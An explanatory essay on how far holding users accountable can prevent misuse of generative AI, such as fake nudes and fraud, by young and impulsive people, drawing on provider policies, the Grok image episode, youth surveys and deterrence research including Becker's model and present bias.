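# How far user accountability can prevent misuse of generative AI by impulsive and young people

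## What user accountability is and how it is meant to prevent misuse

User accountability means making people who misuse an AI system face consequences for it. The mildest consequence is usually a closed account, and more serious ones include school discipline, lawsuits and prosecution. Misuse means using an AI system to harm someone else or break the law, such as by making a fake nude of a classmate or having a chatbot draft a scam message. A chatbot that encourages its own user to self-harm is a different problem, which user accountability does little to address because the user is the victim.

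Companies that offer generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or code on request) write user accountability into their rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, include the sentence "We hold people accountable for inappropriate use of our services" and list loss of access as a possible penalty. Forbidden uses include harassment, fraud and non-consensual intimate content. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Le Chat from November 2025. All six made users solely responsible for inputs and outputs, under threat of suspension or termination, but none gave clear criteria for which violations lead to which penalty. The paper is mainly about fairness to consumers, but this vagueness also matters for prevention, because it is hard for users to weigh a penalty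 without knowing what triggers it.

### Where misuse can be stopped

Take a student who wants a fake nude of a classmate. Four things stand between the wish and the harm:

- **The user's restraint.** The student may decide not to try.
- **The product's limits.** The service may not offer photo editing to this account, or may block the request with a filter before the model receives it.
- **The model's refusal.** Developers train models to decline certain requests, so the model may return no image.
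- **The response afterwards.** The company, the school, the victim or the police may act once someone has made or shared the image.

Users are held accountable after misuse, but most of accountability's preventive value depends on users restraining themselves beforehand. A student has to think of the consequences before acting and find them likely and unpleasant enough to stop.

Large providers combine all four. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company trains its models to refuse operational help with violence, automated systems flag suspicious activity, and trained staff review what the systems flag. OpenAI then bans offenders, tries to stop them from opening new accounts, and notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others. Google's *A roadmap for safer generative AI for young people* describes checks running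 from the user's input to the model's output, some of them specific to teenagers. Engineers call this layering defence-in-depth, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as several independent safeguards arranged so that others remain if one fails. There is a good case for including accountability among them, because the threat of prosecution remains when a clever prompt defeats a filter or when a person runs a downloaded model at home without any company filter.

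Problems arise when a company relies on accountability alone. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. On 3 January 2026, X warned that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploads it. Nine days later, a legal scholar writing in the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) noted that it was unclear what action, if any, X had taken against any user. Meanwhile, the images had continued to appear. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that the researcher Genevieve Oh had counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudified" images an hour over a full day in the week after the warning.

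On 8 January X limited Grok's image generation to users who paid for certain features. The number of images then fell significantly, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026) found that the share of sampled images showing people in minimal attire also fell, from about half around the turn of the year to below 10% by 13–14 January.

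These events are imperfect evidence, because nobody measured how many users saw the warning, interest may have been fading anyway, and a paywall makes users easier to identify, so deterrence could explain some of the fall. The limits also didn't cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still make such images in private. Still, the sharp fall followed a change to the product, and nothing comparable followed the threat. Ofcom, the British regulator, has pursued the company. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), opened on 12 January and still open in October, concerns X's own legal duties to protect its users.

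### Three example users

Misusers differ, and a measure that stops one may do nothing to another. Three invented people make the differences easier to keep in view.

The **15-year-old** takes a few minutes to make a fake nude of a classmate on a phone while friends watch and laugh. The motive could be to humiliate the classmate or to retaliate after a rejection. Teachers describe students using synthetic explicit images for both reasons in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of research on AI safety for young people.

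A 17-year-old might spend several weeks planning a fraud, using a chatbot to draft messages from a fictitious seller, testing them on strangers, and working out how to receive the money. He is legally a minor, but he is not acting impulsively.

A 30-year-old woman quarrels with a former partner. Within an hour, she uses an AI system to fabricate abusive messages in his name and sends them to his employer. On an ordinary day, she would think this was mad.

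Youth and haste do not always occur together in these cases. If youth weakens deterrence, the 15-year-old and the 17-year-old should both be hard to deter. If acting in the heat of the moment weakens it, the 17-year-old should respond to the threat of punishment and the 30-year-old should not. A rule that applies only to minors would not cover the 30-year-old.

### What deterrence is, and what else a penalty can do

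Deterrence is preventing an act through fear of a consequence. Loughran, Brame and colleagues (2015), in *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents*, distinguish two forms. General deterrence works on everyone who hears about a punishment, as when a school suspends one student and the others take note. Specific deterrence works on the person punished, who has experienced the consequences of an offence. General deterrence therefore depends on other people learning of the punishment, but AI companies rarely make punishments public. OpenAI handles most enforcement directly with the user, so a banned user's classmates may never hear of the ban.

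A penalty can do useful things besides deter, and arguments about accountability often run them together.

*Incapacitation* removes the ability to offend. Prison prevents some crimes simply by confining the prisoner, and a ban does something similar on a smaller scale. A ban works even if the user never thought about being banned, but it usually comes after at least one offence and applies only to the service that imposed it.

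*Moral education* aims to change what a person thinks is right. If the 15-year-old understands how the image hurt the classmate, he may refrain next time because he thinks it is wrong, even if he is certain nobody would find out.

*Redress* repairs the victim's position, for instance through damages or an order to delete the image. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001, revised March 2026) distinguishes tort, the law of private wrongs, from criminal law. The injured person decides whether to bring a tort case, while a criminal case is between the whole political community and the accused.

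*Blame* is the judgement that someone did wrong and must answer for it. On the view of punishment as communication, the central purpose of punishing is to convey deserved condemnation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this view perhaps the most influential recent version of retributivism. Blame also requires responsibility. *We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships* (2025) argues that a person who is not responsible for violating a norm cannot be held accountable for it.

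A finding that threats do not deter 15-year-olds would be a reason not to rely on discipline to prevent further images. Schools would still have reason to discipline students, because the classmate who was harmed is owed redress and the act deserves blame.

### Becker's model

The standard account of how deterrence works comes from economics. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treated offending as a choice like any other: a person offends if the expected utility of doing so exceeds the utility of spending the same time and resources on something else. Let *Y* be the gain from the offence, including psychological gain, *p* the probability of conviction, *f* the cost of the punishment in the same units, and *U* the function that turns gains and losses into utility. Then

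EU = *p* · *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) · *U*(*Y*)

The first term covers the case in which the offender is caught and keeps the gain minus the punishment, and the second covers the case in which the offender gets away with it. For a person who is neutral about risk, *U* is a straight line and the expression simplifies to *Y* − *pf*. If not offending has a value of zero, the person refrains when *pf*, the chance of punishment times its severity, is greater than the gain *Y*.

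Here is the calculation for the 17-year-old, with numbers invented purely for illustration. The fraud is worth 50 points to him.

| Situation | Chance he believes in | Cost as he feels it now | Chance × cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 1,000 | 20 | Goes ahead |
| Detection triples | 6% | 1,000 | 60 | Refrains |
| Punishment triples | 2% | 3,000 | 60 | Refrains |
| Detection triples, but he does not know it | 2% | 1,000 | 20 | Goes ahead |
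| Detection triples, but punishment is a year off and he counts it at half | 6% | 500 | 30 | Goes ahead |

The table lists the three properties of punishment that deterrence researchers usually discuss: certainty (how likely it is), severity (how heavy) and celerity (how swift). Becker's formula has separate terms only for certainty and severity, so delay has to be counted as a reduction in how severe the punishment feels beforehand. Present bias, the habit of giving extra weight to whatever happens now, makes that reduction larger.

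For a risk-neutral person, certainty and severity of punishment are interchangeable, as the table shows. Becker concluded that, because police and courts cost money, the cheapest policy if offenders were risk-neutral would be to catch almost none of them and punish those few very harshly. He saw something similar in English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, which combined harsh sentences with low rates of capture. A stern warning in a chatbot's terms of service is a similar approach, since it costs almost nothing to write.

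Real offenders do not seem to treat the chance and severity of punishment as interchangeable. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a research summary by the National Institute of Justice, an agency of the US Department of Justice, reports that the chance of being caught deters far more than the severity of punishment, partly because offenders know little about the penalties for particular crimes. Becker's explanation was that offenders like risk. A 2% chance of losing 3,000 and a 6% chance of losing 1,000 have the same expected loss, but someone who likes risk prefers the first, so raising the chance of capture deters him more than raising the penalty. The summary also reports no evidence that a higher likelihood of conviction or imprisonment adds to the deterrent effect of being caught. The chance of detection is therefore probably the most important figure to watch for AI misuse.

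A review of deterrence studies published by NSI, a US research company, concludes that perceived risk has the most influence on behaviour, and notes that it often differs greatly from actual risk (NSI, 2024). A company could therefore double its detection rate without deterring any more people if its users did not notice the change.

The model requires that the prospect of punishment has some influence on the choice, so that a greater risk of punishment leads to fewer offences. Becker said explicitly that it does not assume perfect knowledge or "lightning-fast calculation". The 17-year-old has weeks in which that prospect could influence the decision. It is much less clear whether it has any influence on the 15-year-old, whose friends are leaning over the phone.

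### The argument under test

The case against relying on user accountability has five premises:

1. Deterrence needs a person who foresees a consequence and weighs it when acting.
2. Impulsive and young users often do not do this.
3. Punishment for misusing AI is unlikely and slow.
4. Exposure limits, meaning rules or designs that keep people out of a risky situation without depending on their good judgement inside it, reduce harm in a comparable group.
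5. AI products can have such limits at acceptable cost.

The conclusion is that preventing misuse by these users should rest mainly on exposure limits, with accountability in a supporting role.

Premises 1 and 2 concern the user's mind, while premise 3 concerns the user's circumstances, so they can fail separately. If punishment is rare and late, even the patient 17-year-old may reasonably go ahead, for reasons unrelated to premise 2. There is some reason to expect low detection in schools, because *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* cites teachers who said that students may not report synthetic explicit images for fear of being labelled informers.

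Premises 1 to 3 would show only that threats are weak. The argument also needs premises 4 and 5 because the alternatives could be weaker still or have unacceptable drawbacks. Premise 4 draws on a comparison with graduated driver licensing, which lets new drivers into riskier conditions in stages. The comparison is limited because a teenager who is restricted on one chatbot can download another. Premise 5 is perhaps the most contestable of the five, since "acceptable" depends on how much privacy and useful access people are willing to give up.

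Premise 1 also has a weakness, because a threat can deter someone long before the moment of action. A student who has seen a classmate suspended may never install a nudification tool (software that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude), and so would never have to weigh the consequences of using it in a heated moment. This kind of deterrence requires foresight, but not necessarily at the moment of temptation.

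Supporters of user accountability argue that clear rules and real consequences work on most people, including the young. Loughran and colleagues found that even among serious adolescent offenders, reoffending was strongly tied to how certain they thought arrest was. The argument does not require threats to deter everyone. The Niskanen Center's *Certainty as a foundation for justice* describes highly certain punishment as a form of triage that deters the people who respond to threats and leaves scarce resources for those who don't. Supporters can also argue that a penalty falls on the person who did wrong, whereas limiting teenagers' exposure to the tools also restricts the many who would never have made a harmful image.

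On this view, the Grok episode shows that empty threats fail. X announced consequences without showing that it had imposed any, and the contracts that Pandit and colleagues read do not tell users what consequences they will face. Proper enforcement might do far better. Research supports that possibility but does not guarantee it. An earlier version of the National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* quotes the criminologist Daniel Nagin's finding that deterrent effects "range from none to seemingly very large".

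Both sides think the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, and both would ban the 17-year-old and report him to the police. They disagree about how many people resemble the 15-year-old and the 30-year-old, and about whether anyone can make detection in private conversations with a machine likely enough for the rest to take it seriously.

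## How young people misuse generative AI

Most young people in the United States and Europe now use generative AI. Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that studies children and media, surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 for a census released in June. Of these children, 86% used AI and nearly a quarter used it every day. More than four in ten said no parent had ever talked with them about AI safety. Three-quarters said their school had discussed what they could use AI for, but only just over half had learned how to use it safely, according to *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026), a summary from SSRS, the firm that ran the survey in March.

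A second census, described in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), gives a lower figure of 65%, but it covered only AI use in free time. The institute, part of Common Sense Media, found that 36% of 9-year-olds had used AI in their free time, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13.

European figures are similar. *European children's use and understanding of Generative AI* (Staksrud, Mascheroni and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 countries. *PT supports new EU Kids Online study* (2026), a notice from Portugal's internet registry, .PT, puts use in Portugal at 85%, ten points above the European average, which implies an average of about 75%. In Italy, the share was 70% at ages 9–10 and 98% at ages 15–16, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU Kids Online*.

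These numbers matter mainly for judging the burden of restrictions, because a limit on what teenagers can do with AI now affects nearly all of them. They are a poor measure of misuse, since a teenager can use a chatbot every day for homework without harming anyone.

### How many make fake nudes

The best-documented misuse by young people is making fake nude images of their peers. Two American surveys conducted within four months of each other produced very different figures for it.

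*Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), by Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, reports on a survey of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20. Of these, 2% admitted making a fake nude of someone else. *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026) analysed answers from 557 teenagers aged 13 to 17. In this group, 55.3% reported making at least one image with a nudification tool, and 36.3% said someone had made an image of them without their consent.

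Much of the gap in the first pair of figures arises because the surveys asked different questions. Thorn asked only about images "of someone else", while Steel asked about images of oneself, peers and adults, made with and without permission. In the abstract of Steel's article, 55.3% is the share of respondents who had made at least one image, but in the results section, 55% is the share who had used a nudification tool on a picture of *themselves*.

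A self-image of this kind can still break the law. Steel notes that US federal law has no exception for images that teenagers make consensually, although prosecutors often choose education over charges. Such an image has no unwilling victim, however, and Steel suggests that lawmakers consider exempting consensual images between people of the same age. Thorn's 2% would be best compared with the share who made images of peers without permission. The text of Steel's article doesn't give that percentage, but it does report that boys did this more than girls.

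Self-images can't explain the gap between the two surveys' figures for victims, though. In Thorn's survey, 6% said someone had made a fake nude of them, a sixth of Steel's figure. A third survey, Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), asked 1,314 teenagers about AI-generated sexual content of any kind, including content showing fictional characters. Of the 44% who had seen such content, 11% had seen some that showed themselves. That is about 5% of all the teenagers, close to Thorn's figure.

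| | Thorn | Steel | Common Sense Media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | September–October 2024 | January 2025 | November–December 2025 |
| Sample | 1,200 aged 13–20 | 557 aged 13–17 | 1,314 aged 13–17 |
| Made an image | 2%, of someone else | 55%, of themselves | 8%, of anyone, real or fictional |
| Appeared in one | 6% | 36%, without consent | About 5% had seen one of themselves |

Steel's sample may be unusual. The survey company showed 9,098 parents the consent form and the full list of questions, and 967 agreed. Those parents may differ from the ones who refused, for example because something had already happened to their child. In the extreme case that none of the other parents' children had been victims, the 202 victims in the sample would be about 2% of 9,098. The true rate is surely higher, but because almost 90% of parents refused, the error in the survey's estimate could be large.

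The answers themselves may also be unreliable. Parents consented on behalf of children aged 13 to 17, but 264 respondents then gave an age outside that range, and Steel excluded them. Steel also removed people who rushed or failed attention checks, and found no significant difference between teenagers who answered alone and those who had someone with them.

The lower figures are more believable, but the two surveys behind them are not fully independent. Both used panels that reached teenagers through their parents, and the same firm, Burson, helped run both. They probably also miss some offenders. In the Common Sense Media survey, teenagers answered on a parent's device, where some would not admit to a serious crime.

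The three surveys don't support a single number, but the share of American teenagers who have made a fake nude of someone they know is probably in the low single digits. Thorn's figure for 13- to 17-year-olds was 1%. The Common Sense Media survey's figure was 8%, but that includes images of fictional characters and of the respondents themselves.

Even 1% of students is enough to cause serious harm. In a school of 1,000, that is ten people, and each can target many others. According to Common Sense Media, a group of boys at Westfield High School in New Jersey made fake nudes of more than 30 girls in October 2023.

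The low rate does not show whether fear of consequences already restrains the other 99%, as supporters of user accountability could argue. Most of them may have no wish to make such an image, or may think it cruel, and the surveys did not record why people had refrained.

None of the three surveys measured fraud or hacking with chatbots, so there is no comparable estimate of how many teenagers resemble the 17-year-old fraudster.

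### Why people make them

The most detailed evidence on motives comes from adults. For *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, Flynn, Powell and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten Australians aged 22 to 53, eight of them men, who had made and shared fake sexual images without consent. For younger people, Thorn collected short written answers from the 24 respondents who admitted making such images. Both groups are small, but the reasons they gave overlap.

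Curiosity came up in both studies. A 15-year-old boy told Thorn he had wanted "to see what it would look like". Flynn and colleagues found that their interviewees were often curious about the technology itself, especially those over 35, who had grown up without anything like it. Curiosity was rarely the only motive, since all ten interviewees later shared what they had made.

Friends encouraged some of this misuse. An 18-year-old woman in Thorn's survey made an image because someone dared her to. One of the Australian men made sexual images of male friends for bachelor parties and enjoyed being the centre of attention. Another said his friends admired his skill and asked how he had done it.

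Revenge was the clearest motive for causing harm. A 14-year-old boy told Thorn that he wanted to get back at people who had bullied him. In the Australian interviews, the people who wanted revenge were angry with former partners.

**Money** came up only in the victims' accounts. Flynn and colleagues also interviewed 15 victims, and four said that someone they had met online had threatened to send fake images to their friends unless they paid.

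All of these motives were easier to act on because the images were easy to make. One interviewee searched on Google, found a website and uploaded a picture. Of Thorn's 24 creators, 71% had found their tools through social media and 53% through a search engine. Ease of use probably matters most for impulsive users. If the tool had taken a weekend to set up, the 15-year-old would have had time to reconsider after his friends went home.

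Neither study measured how long people deliberated, so classifying the motives as impulsive or planned takes some guesswork. Dares and sexual arousal look impulsive. One 18-year-old told Thorn he "WASN'T thinking straight". Blackmail is planned, because the blackmailer has to find a victim, make contact and arrange payment. Curiosity could be either, but acting on it often takes only a few idle minutes.

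Misuse for jokes or revenge is harder to classify as impulsive or planned. The man who made images for bachelor parties also had some printed on T-shirts, which takes some planning. Another man, furious after a break-up, put fake images of his former partner on three dating apps. He said that his ex deserved it, but he also avoided photographs that someone could trace back to him.

The second case fits neither side of the argument well. The man clearly foresaw that he might be caught, so strong emotion had not stopped him from thinking ahead. But he responded to the risk by hiding better, and went ahead anyway.

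### What young people believe about the law

The threat of prosecution can deter only someone who knows that the act is a crime. Thorn asked whether it is legal for a person under 18 to make a fake nude of another minor. Among teenagers, 78% said it was illegal, 20% said it was legal and 2% said it depended. The majority was right, because federal law bans producing sexual images of minors, including AI-generated ones, even if the child shown is not real.

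In Becker's model, teenagers who think the images are legal put the chance of conviction at zero, so a longer sentence would not deter them. They may still fear a suspension or their parents' reaction. Their misunderstanding is one of the easier problems to fix, since a school can tell students in a single lesson that the images are illegal.

People who knew the law might still not apply it to their own case. In Thorn's survey, 84% of young people said these images do harm. Several of the adults Flynn and colleagues interviewed agreed in principle but made an exception for themselves. One said images are harmful when people make them maliciously and pass them off as real, but harmless when they are "clearly done as a joke". He had made images of a friend whom others were teasing for seeming gay, and he considered them harmless.

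Teenagers may reason in the same way. In the Common Sense Media survey, 82% of those who had seen AI-generated sexual content thought that making it without permission should be illegal, but 23% agreed that it was less harmful than real pornography because "no one gets hurt". A warning that fake nudes are a crime may therefore fail to reach a student who thinks of the image as a joke, and might work better if it specifically described making one as a joke.

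### Whom victims tell

Adults can't punish anyone for an image they never hear about, and many victims don't tell them. Of the 82 victims in Thorn's survey, 34% told a parent or another trusted family member, 23% told their school and 21% went to the police. The most common response was to block the person responsible, which 48% did, but blocking doesn't alert anyone who could impose a penalty.

Teenage victims were more likely to tell someone than those aged 18 to 20. Of the teenagers, 48% told a parent or family member, 34% told their school and 30% told the police. These figures come from only 45 people, so they could easily be off by ten points or more. They also leave out victims who never found out that an image existed.

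People who had not been victims expected to act differently from those who had. When Thorn asked what they would do, 62% said they would tell a parent and 53% said they would go to the police. If potential offenders also expect victims to report more often than they do, they may overestimate their chance of being caught, which would help deterrence. That effect would probably fade once they saw an incident go unreported.

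Embarrassment and fear of blame are plausible reasons for the silence. Common Sense Media found that 53% of teenagers would be more likely to tell a trusted adult about AI-generated sexual content if they knew the adult would not blame them. Among those who had seen such content, only 13% would feel comfortable discussing disturbing examples with a teacher or school counsellor. Treating victims better is worthwhile in itself, and it could also make punishment more certain by encouraging more of them to report.

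### Two cases from 2026

Some cases reach the police. In Knightdale, North Carolina, a teenage boy faces several charges of sexual exploitation of a minor over AI-generated images of girls. Police told the local broadcaster WRAL that a court order to take him into custody was dated 18 June 2026 (Littlehales, 2026, in *Parents*). Parents said the images were made from ordinary photographs, some from social media, and that the girls attended local public schools. The school district said it had no student enrolled under the name the parents gave.

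The case shows that prosecutors can bring serious charges against a minor under existing law. State law on child sexual abuse images does not distinguish between real photographs and AI-generated ones. However, one mother said the boy had altered her daughter's photograph in a way that did not lead to a charge.

The case also shows why general deterrence is difficult with juveniles. Police withheld the boy's name and most other details because state law protects young suspects and victims. There are good reasons for that protection, but it means other teenagers may learn of the penalty only through rumour, or not at all.

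According to Common Sense Media, a Louisiana middle school expelled a girl for starting a fight with the boy she accused of making the AI-generated nudes in which she appeared. The case made national news in January 2026. A school may have to punish fighting, but classmates who saw only the expulsion would have learned that being a victim can get a girl expelled, which gives the next victim a reason to stay silent.

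### Whether adults misuse these tools less

The evidence that teenagers misuse generative AI more than adults do is thin. The best comparison is a survey of 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, which Flynn and colleagues cite. About 8% admitted creating, sharing or threatening to share a digitally altered sexual image of someone. Younger people and men were more likely to admit it.

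That supports a link with youth, but the 8% can't be compared directly with Thorn's 2% because it covers sharing and threats as well as creation, and includes images altered without AI. The survey's "younger" people may also be in their twenties, too old for rules for minors to apply.

Surveys of teenagers show no clear decline with age either. Steel found no significant differences between 13- and 17-year-olds in any of the activities measured. In Thorn's survey the rate was 1% among those aged 13 to 17 and 2% among those aged 18 to 20, but there were only 24 creators, too few for that difference to mean much. Older respondents have also had more years to do it at least once.

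The Australian interviews show that adults act in anger too. After an affair with an employee ended, one man sent fake sexual images of her to workplace WhatsApp groups and to another group that included her adult daughter. He said he had felt "out of control" and had not known he was capable of it. His case closely resembles that of the invented 30-year-old.

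## Impulsivity and why it weakens the threat of punishment

Impulsivity is a tendency to act on immediate urges with little regard for later consequences. Psychologists use the word for several habits, which weaken the threat of punishment in different ways. *Impulsivity during adolescent development* (Gebru, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 analyses of a study that has followed 11,878 American children from the age of 9 or 10. It describes impulsivity as acting without enough forethought, having trouble controlling responses to emotion, and preferring immediate rewards to delayed ones. Other researchers add a taste for excitement, one of four facets in a widely used scheme by the psychologists Whiteside and Lynam, which *The impulsive behavior short scale–8 (I-8)* summarises.

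### What each part does to a threat

A person who acts without forethought does not think of the penalty, so its size makes no difference. Steep discounting means thinking of the penalty but giving it little weight because it comes later.

**Sensation seeking** is the enjoyment of exciting and risky activities. It mainly affects how rewarding an offence feels. For some people, the chance of getting caught may even be part of the fun, so a stronger warning could make the offence more attractive.

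Whiteside and Lynam use the term **urgency** for rash acts under intense negative emotion. *Clarifying the Role of Negative Emotions* explains that later researchers added a positive form because high spirits can also make people rash. The 30-year-old who fabricates messages after a quarrel shows the negative form, and the 15-year-old laughing with his friends shows the positive one.

These habits do not reliably occur together. *Using rodent data to elucidate dopaminergic mechanisms of ADHD* cites studies in which people's descriptions of their own impulsivity were only weakly related to how steeply they discounted delayed rewards. But Neuroscience News reports that researchers found a general factor shared by many measures of impulsivity, much like general intelligence. Both findings could be true, since measures can share a factor and still predict one another poorly.

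Not thinking about the future and not caring about it seem to predict different crimes. Nagin and Pogarsky (2004), in *Time and Punishment*, measured both in 6,504 American adolescents. Only poor impulse control, or failing to consider the future, predicted violence. Discounting, or caring less about the future, better predicted property offences. If AI misuse follows the same pattern, a fake nude made in anger would resemble the violent offences, and the 17-year-old's fraud the property offences.

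### Ignorance and deliberate risk

People also break rules for reasons other than impulsivity. Some don't know the rule, and telling them may be enough to stop them. In Thorn's survey, a fifth of teenagers thought that fake nudes of minors were legal.

Others know the rule and decide that the risk is worth taking. Sloan and Eldred (2015), in *Do preferences of drinker-drivers differ?*, studied drink-driving in eight American cities and concluded that it was mostly a deliberate choice, although drinker-drivers also tended to be more impulsive. They may even be judging the odds fairly, since Sloan (2020), in *Drinking and Driving*, puts the chance that police stop or arrest a drunk driver at 1–2% at most. The sensible way to deter people who weigh the risk like this is to catch more of them and make sure that others know.

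Neither remedy does much for someone who knows the rule and would dislike the penalty but isn't thinking about either. That person needs an obstacle or a delay that works whatever he is thinking about. But a school that sees only the fake image can't easily tell whether its maker acted out of ignorance, calculation or impulse.

### Adding present bias to the sum

In Becker's model, a risk-neutral person refrains when *pf*, the chance of punishment times its cost, is greater than the gain *Y*. Present bias adds one number to this. Let *b* be the weight a person gives to anything that happens later, where 1 means full weight. The person now refrains only if

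*b* × *p* × *f* > *Y*

Suppose an offence brings a gain of 4 now and a 3% chance of a penalty worth 200 later. The expected penalty is 6, so a patient person refrains. An impulsive person who gives later penalties half their full weight counts it as only 3 and goes ahead. With these invented numbers, the threat fails to deter anyone who gives later penalties less than two-thirds of their full weight.

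| Situation | Gain as felt now | Cost as felt now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient person | 4 | 6 | Refrains |
| Impulsive person | 4 | 3 | Goes ahead |
| Impulsive person, chance raised to 5% | 4 | 5 | Refrains |
| Impulsive person, penalty raised to 300 | 4 | 4.5 | Refrains |
| Impulsive person, deciding a week ahead | 2 | 3 | Refrains |
| Either person, penalty doesn't come to mind | 4 | 0 | Goes ahead |

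When the impulsive person decides a week ahead, the gain is also in the future, so he halves the weight he gives to both the gain and the punishment, and he refrains. A week later the gain is immediate and he changes his mind, although he has learned nothing new. Economists call this a preference reversal.

Whether reversals happen depends on how value falls with delay. In *Impulsivity and self-control as timeless concepts*, van Baal, Walasek and colleagues compare two standard formulas for the value of something delayed by *D*, where *k* sets how steep the discounting is. Exponential discounting, e^(−*kD*), shrinks value at a constant rate and never produces a reversal. Hyperbolic discounting, 1/(1 + *kD*), shrinks value at a rate that is highest near the present, so it can produce one. Counting everything later at half is a rough version of the hyperbolic curve.

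Reversals help explain why a threat can deter someone well before the moment of temptation, even if it would fail at that moment.

van Baal and colleagues object to treating discounting as a measure of impulsivity at all. In their view, impulsivity is a lack of reflection. Someone can think carefully and still choose a smaller reward now, or choose a larger, later one on a whim. The objection is a good one, because the person who counts later costs at half is still doing a calculation, and a higher penalty can still change its result. It can't do so when the penalty never comes to mind. If the 15-year-old thinks about punishment on one occasion in four, even a terrifying penalty will stop him at most a quarter of the time.

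### Why longer punishments add little

Lengthening a prison sentence adds time at the end, and people who heavily discount the future give that time the least weight. *Criminal Discount Factors and Deterrence* (Mastrobuoni and Rivers, 2016) estimates the size of this effect using a 2006 Italian pardon that released more than 20,000 prisoners early. Those who later received a new sentence of at least two years also had to serve the time the pardon had spared them. Two people with the same original sentence could therefore face different penalties for the same new crime, depending on when they had first entered prison.

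The researchers followed the former prisoners for 17 months and examined how reoffending fell as the possible sentence grew. They estimated that each year of prison counted for 74% as much as the year before it. At that rate, the years of a five-year sentence count as 1, 0.74, 0.55, 0.41 and 0.30, or about three in total. Another five years add only about two-thirds of a year, so doubling a five-year sentence makes it feel 22% worse. Doubling a ten-year sentence makes it feel only 5% worse. With a more conventional figure of 95%, the increases would be 77% and 60%.

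This finding applies to long punishments. At 74% a year, a week's delay makes almost no difference, so a two-week suspension should feel nearly twice as bad as a one-week suspension. Present bias alone does not make longer punishments useless either. If people give everything later half the weight, doubling the penalty still makes it feel twice as bad, as the table implies. Harsher penalties add little deterrence when people discount steeply from one year to the next, or when they do not think about the penalty at all.

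### Whether swift punishment helps

*Integrating Celerity, Impulsivity, and Extralegal Sanction Threats* (Nagin and Pogarsky, 2001) tested whether swifter punishment deters more, as it should if delay weakens a threat, in a survey of 252 University of Arizona students about drinking and driving. Swiftness made no difference. The certainty and severity of punishment both predicted offending, and certainty was a much more robust predictor than severity. Consequences outside the law deterred students at least as much as legal ones.

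The present-bias model predicts that the severity of punishment matters less to people who are more focused on the present. In *Does the Perceived Risk of Punishment Deter Criminally Prone Individuals?*, Wright, Caspi and colleagues (2004) note that severity had about four times as much effect on strongly future-oriented students as on present-oriented ones. They also note that the tests for such differences were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence for the prediction.

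A larger experiment also found that faster punishment did not deter drivers more. Dušek and Traxler (2024), in *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, randomised whether a Czech town sent about 11,250 speed-camera tickets within four days or, typically, after two to four weeks. Drivers who received a ticket became 34–44% less likely to speed, regardless of how quickly it arrived. Delays of up to three months during an earlier backlog also made no difference to speeding, although they made drivers less likely to pay their fines on time.

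The result surprised experts. Of the crime scholars whom Dušek and Traxler surveyed, 48% thought swiftness played a major role in deterrence. However, the experiment measured what drivers learned from a punishment they had already received, not whether the prospect of a quick ticket would have stopped them from speeding.

The weak effect of speed has several possible explanations. Jaynes and Wilson (2022) suggest in *Dreading delayed punishment* that people may prefer immediate punishment because they dread the wait, which would make a delayed penalty worse. In *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence*, Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues report a laboratory experiment in which deterrence was weaker at intermediate delays than at short or long ones. Present bias is another possible explanation. If a person gives everything after the present moment half weight, a penalty in four days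 is discounted as much as one in three months. A consequence would escape the discount only if it arrived while the person was still deciding.

Prompt punishment can also limit how long someone keeps offending. Drivers who got their tickets sooner slowed down sooner, and a prompt ban gives a user less time to make more images, even if it deters nobody else.

### Whether impulsive people respond less to threats

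The theory so far suggests that threats should work worst on impulsive people, but there is also a good argument that they should work best on them. Threats can deter only people who are tempted to offend. Someone who finds an offence repellent will not commit it however light the penalty, so a heavier penalty changes nothing. Wright and colleagues compare this to cutting the price of beef, which increases sales but not to vegetarians.

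Pogarsky (2002), in *Identifying "Deterrable" Offenders*, asked 412 students whether they would drive home after drinking, using an imagined situation. He classed 62% as deterrable and the other 38% as unresponsive to legal threats. More than half of the unresponsive group were "acute conformists", who obey the rules anyway. The rest were "incorrigible", and threats had no effect on their intentions.

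This result is weak evidence that threats fail on the people most likely to offend, because the classification largely guaranteed it. Pogarsky classed students as incorrigible partly because removing all risk of capture did not change their answers. Wright and colleagues also point out that these students were no more impulsive than the others.

Wright and colleagues analysed a study of about 1,000 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972–73. Researchers had measured the participants' self-control repeatedly since early childhood. At 18 and 21, participants estimated how often they would get caught if they committed various crimes on ten different days. At 26, they reported which of 48 kinds of crime they had committed in the past year.

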